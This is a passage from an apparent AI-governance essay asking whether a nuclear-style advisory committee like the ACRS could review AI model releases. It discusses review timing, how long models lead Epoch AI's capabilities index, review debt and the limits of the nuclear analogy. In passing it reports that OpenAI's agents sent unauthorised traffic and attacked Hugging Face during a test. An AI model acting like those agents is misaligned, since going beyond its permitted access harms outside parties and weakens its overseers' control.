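A committee that reviews methods would be the most likely to ask why the tests stop after an hour when an attacker could keep going for days. If the regulator then changed its tests, it could catch both models. But if the developer's report arrived a month after the annual review, the next review would be 11 months away, and the company could release the model long before then.

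The committee could combine these last two designs. It might spend 240 days a year on methods and keep 120 for two urgent cases of its own choosing. Members would review methods to find faults that affect every case. They would use the reserved days when a particular release couldn't wait, though they would still have to choose those two cases well.

Whether the committee should review every release or select some depends on how many there are. If there were only six a year, it could spend 60 days on each and would not have to guess which ones mattered. Mandatory review is therefore more practical for reactors, which companies rarely build, than for AI models.

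More frequent reports could shorten the wait between methods reviews. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) recommended that the UN panel's working groups report every six months, with a full report each year. It also proposed letting a separate advisory council change the wording by a two-thirds vote, to encourage political support. That may suit a body that needs many governments' support, but a regulator should not be able to rewrite criticism of its own work.

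### Is there enough time for a review?

The ACRS took an average of 2.4 months, or about ten weeks, to issue its letter on an early site permit. AI companies overtake one another faster than that. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* cites an analysis by the research organisation Epoch AI, which combines many test results into a capabilities index. The lead on that index had changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and models had held it for a median of about seven weeks. If a committee had started a ten-week review when each model took the lead, at least half would have lost it before the review ended.

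But a model can still do harm after a better one appears. Customers may keep using it for years, and a late letter could still lead the regulator to restrict it. The seven-week figure is also a median of very different periods. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that GPT-4 led for roughly a year and OpenAI's o1 for a little over three months. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* records that Epoch changed how it calculates the index in November 2026, so a recalculated median might differ.

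A committee could probably review every model that takes the lead. One every seven weeks is seven or eight a year, and the ACRS wrote 22 reports in 2023. Ten-week reviews would overlap, but usually only one or two would be under way at a time. The workload would be much heavier if the committee also had to review every model that never took the lead.

Making a developer wait is more difficult. A ten-week delay before release could erase the company's lead over its competitors, so it would have a strong reason to resist the review or release the model in another country first. The 30-day limit in Hassabis's plan is more realistic, since the heads of several rival companies supported his proposal.

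A committee might manage that, because the ACRS did not work continuously during its ten weeks, and its letter on the Hermes 2 reactor took only about six. An AI committee could save more time by meeting at short notice and reading the regulator's analysis while staff were still writing it. Its contribution would then be harder to trace, as with the ACRS's early reviews.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose publishing two figures for each new generation of AI system: how long the company took to build it and how long an independent team took to check it. They don't think checking has to be faster than building, but they worry about "review debt", which builds up when a company starts on its next model before anyone has resolved the important questions about the last one. Each company would therefore state in advance which checks it must finish before taking the next step.

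Whether a committee's letter arrives in time to affect a company's next model is a more useful test of the committee's speed than whether it arrives within seven weeks. If the next model uses the same filter, a letter about the old one may still arrive in time.

Outside review is not always the slowest part. In May 2026, before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's own engineers noticed some of their agents' unauthorised traffic, but they did not understand its wider significance until an audit about two months later, in July. A committee could not have reviewed the problem sooner unless someone had told it about the traffic.

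### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that researchers who study domestic safety rules are fairly optimistic about adapting nuclear and other established oversight models to AI.

A reactor's owner may need the regulator's permission to alter it, but an AI developer can change a model repeatedly after release, so a committee's letter about the model may soon be out of date. The FDA has a partial solution for medical devices that use AI. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* explains that a manufacturer can agree in advance which changes it may make and which will require a new review. An AI committee could examine such limits once instead of checking each update. However, most of these devices do one narrow job that FDA reviewers can still assess, and listing the acceptable changes to a general-purpose model would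 be much harder.

Regulators of reactors and medicines can also refuse permission before the public faces much risk. AI Now Institute's *Establishing a Regulatory Perimeter* attributes the FDA's strength to its power to keep a drug off the market. A similar check on the release of AI models would come too late for some dangers. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. Advice after release may be of little use for models that anyone can download, since no regulator could recall every copy.

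Nuclear engineers have better ways to measure risk than exist for AI. *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025) describes a 1975 study that estimated the probability of core damage, a release of radiation and the resulting deaths. The study overlooked several causes of accidents, including earthquakes and ageing equipment, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had moved away from it by 1979. But it had rated the kind of accident that happened at Three Mile Island that year among the most probable.

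Numerical risk estimates can be badly wrong, but they give a committee and a regulator something specific to argue about. In the NuScale case, an engineer estimated how often the reactor core might be damaged, and others could challenge his assumptions. An AI committee and a regulator might instead argue about whether a model was "dangerous" while meaning different things by the word. The hazard levels in *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* would give them a common scale, though not a probability of harm.

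The nuclear and AI industries also differ. After Three Mile Island, American nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which their experts inspect one another's plants. The Los Angeles Times article credits the institute with making the industry safer, although its writer sits on the institute's advisory board. He says the companies supplied the best experts and knew that one firm's accident could destroy public confidence in them all. AI companies may share that fear, but he expects few of them to lend key employees or risk exposing their trade secrets. He thinks a peer-review body that paid well could hire enough engineers who worry about AI safety, but a regulator with the same budget might hire them too.

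Another reason to be careful about copying nuclear oversight, according to Guerra and Khlaaf, is that governments are weakening it, partly to supply AI companies with electricity. They cite the 2025 executive orders on the NRC and an Energy Department programme for test reactors that won't need an NRC licence. Several technology companies have a direct interest in faster approvals because they have agreements with reactor developers, including Kairos Power, whose Hermes reactors the ACRS reviewed.

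Demand from AI is probably not the only cause, because long before the AI boom the nuclear industry and its regulators were arguing about how many cases the ACRS should review. But the 2025 orders show how quickly a government can reduce a regulator's independence when it wants a technology in a hurry, as it does with AI. An AI committee created only by a regulator's decision would lack even the statutory protection that the ACRS still has.
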